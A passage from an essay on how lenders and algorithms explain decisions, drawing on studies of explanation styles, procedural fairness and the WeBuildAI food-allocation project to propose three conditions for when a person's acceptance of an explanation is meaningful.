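Of the 50 participants, 44 switched at least once. Some may have switched out of curiosity, since nobody had to drive anywhere, and the experiment can't show how people would behave with money at stake. But people often followed the explanation even though the journey times were on the map. So a lender that prints its full rule on the back of a letter can't assume that Ana has taken it in.

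The contrastive agent is the most relevant to her, because a counterfactual explanation is also a comparison that someone has selected. The agent didn't need to say anything false about the slower routes, as long as it left out the faster ones.

Masters and colleagues then tested an agent that also recommended the wrong route, but gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table ordered by speed. It changed people's minds only 10.7% of the time. Since this agent differed from the others in both respects, we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Still, Ana might be safer with a plain table of debts and the resulting decisions than with a well-written paragraph.

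*Trust Me on This* (2026) tested explanations for AI systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, and found that people's trust didn't always match the quality of the answers.

### What people say they want

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of what people in the United Kingdom thought of four styles of explanation. Participants judged invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused somebody a loan or a promotion. The explanations gave the influence of each factor, the changes that would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people in the same group.

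Nineteen people discussed the cases in a laboratory. Some objected to any judgment based on how other people had behaved, and one complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". Several were happier with a refusal if the explanation showed that the person could have acted differently. One participant couldn't see how anyone could use the information that 1.5% of women had had their accounts frozen.

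In the first of two online experiments, 325 people each saw 12 cases with a single style of explanation or none. Style generally made little difference to how fair they found the decisions. In the second, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, and style did matter. They tended to think worst of the explanation that cited a similar past case, particularly compared with the one that listed changes. People like Ana, who have only one letter, are in the same position as the first group.

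These ratings don't show whether people prefer faithful explanations, because Binns and colleagues made up all the explanations and deliberately left faithfulness aside. Participants gave explanations based on past cases a low rating, but a model that learned from past borrowers does judge Ana by what happened to people like her. A letter that told her this could therefore be more honest than a counterfactual but less popular. The participants were also judging strangers' cases, and only about a quarter of the online participants had ever applied for a loan.

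People seem to care more about having some control than about the style of explanation. In the laboratory study *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019), explaining how an algorithm had divided goods sometimes raised people's sense of fairness and sometimes lowered it, but letting them change the result always raised it.

The *WeBuildAI* project gave people control over the rule itself. It worked with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. The charity's staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Over a year, 23 people, including donors, volunteers, charity staff and employees of recipient organisations, helped to design a three-step algorithm to choose recipients.

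1. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients, and a program learned from the answers how much weight that person gave to poverty, distance and other factors. People could also set the weights themselves, then choose whichever model matched their views better.
2. For each donation, every participant's model ranked the possible recipients.
3. The system added up the rankings. With three candidates, a first place earned 2 points, a second place 1 and a third place none. If one model ranked them A, B, C and another B, C, A, then B won with 3 points, ahead of A with 2 and C with 1.

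Participants trusted the finished algorithm and thought it fair. On past data, it sent more food to needier organisations than the staff had sent them, without making deliveries less efficient. Kolářová and Schmude write that taking part also made people more willing to accept decisions that sent a donation elsewhere.

This acceptance is better evidence than satisfaction with a letter, because the participants knew what the algorithm weighed and had helped set the weights. But only 15 of them finished every individual session. According to Lee and colleagues, the others dropped out because their schedules or jobs changed, though some might have been less enthusiastic. Nobody who depended on the food took part. The researchers had no contact details for these people and relied on the staff who served them, so we can't tell from the project whether they would have accepted the algorithm.

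### Three conditions

When Ana puts up with a letter, her acceptance is better evidence that the explanation is acceptable if three conditions hold:

1. She knows that the explanation is a simplification.
2. She would still accept it after learning what it leaves out.
3. She could contest it.

These conditions are a synthesis, and none of the authors discussed here proposes all three. Sullivan comes closest to the first when she requires people to understand what an explanation is for and where it stops being reliable. Babic and colleagues come closest to the second when they write in a footnote that the more a narrative misleads, the worse it is as a justification. Kolářová and Schmude come closest to the third, since they want justifications to invite objections and people to have simple ways of making them.

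To meet the first condition, a lender has to tell people what the explanation can safely be used for. Printing "This is a simplified explanation" at the bottom of every letter wouldn't have helped Ana, who needed to know that "2 points per thousand" holds only for small changes in her debt. "Get your debt down to 7" is good advice even if she doesn't know that somebody rounded the figure, but that doesn't make the condition too strict. The advice is good because it works, and the lender can show this by running its model, without relying on her acceptance as evidence.

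Researchers could test the second condition by asking people whether they accept a letter, revealing what it leaves out, and asking again. If 90 out of 100 people accepted Ben's letter at first, but only 15 still did after hearing about the postcode deduction, the initial acceptance would be evidence of how the letter reads, not of whether people have reason to accept it. In a comparable experiment by Chromik and colleagues, cited by Shymanski and her co-authors, people who had received inadequate explanations overestimated how well they understood a system, and rated their understanding lower after a test.

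This condition has two weaknesses. Nobody can take in everything that a short account of a 200-factor model leaves out, so somebody has to choose what to reveal. That person should be independent, because a lender might reveal only the harmless parts. People's second answers can also be bad. A man who expects banks to treat him badly may not bother to object to the deduction, and someone from a richer district may approve of it because it doesn't affect her. Both would still accept the explanation after learning the truth, but their acceptance wouldn't show that Ben has good reason to accept his letter.

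The third condition matters because a lack of objections is evidence only when objecting is easy. Suppose ten refused applicants each have a good complaint. If each has a 60% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. If objecting takes a lawyer and each has only a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody does is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A lender that receives no complaints could learn a lot in the first case and almost nothing in the second. Kolářová and Schmude cite cookie notices as a warning that people tend to give up when they have to protect their own rights without simple means of doing so.

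An easy appeal isn't enough, though. Ben could have a free appeal and never use it, because nothing in his letter suggests he should. Kolářová and Schmude also insist that institutions, not individuals, should be responsible for checking whether decisions are legitimate.

The table applies the conditions to two letters that Ana and Ben might have received and two better ones.

| Letter | Does the person know it is a simplification? | Would they accept it after learning the rest? | Could they contest it? |
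|---|---|---|---|
| To Ana: "We take off 2 points for each thousand of debt." | No | Not as advice, because she would pay off 2,500 and the lender would refuse her again | Not usefully, until the second refusal shows that something is wrong |
| To Ana: "Get your debt down to 7. We have rounded this down to be safe, and it isn't how we work out your score." | Yes | Probably, because it costs her only about 70 more than she strictly needs to pay | Yes, if the lender also sends her data and she can reach somebody who can correct it |
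| To Ben: "Your debt was too high." | No | No, because the limit for him is about half the limit for other people | In theory, but he doesn't know what to object to |
| To Ben: "In short, your debt and your postcode counted against you. Elsewhere, we would have approved you." | Yes | Probably, as an explanation | Yes, if somebody with the power to change the decision will hear him |

Ana's better letter is acceptable only as advice, not as a defence of the lender's rule. Ben might accept his better letter as an explanation because it shows him which part of the decision to challenge.
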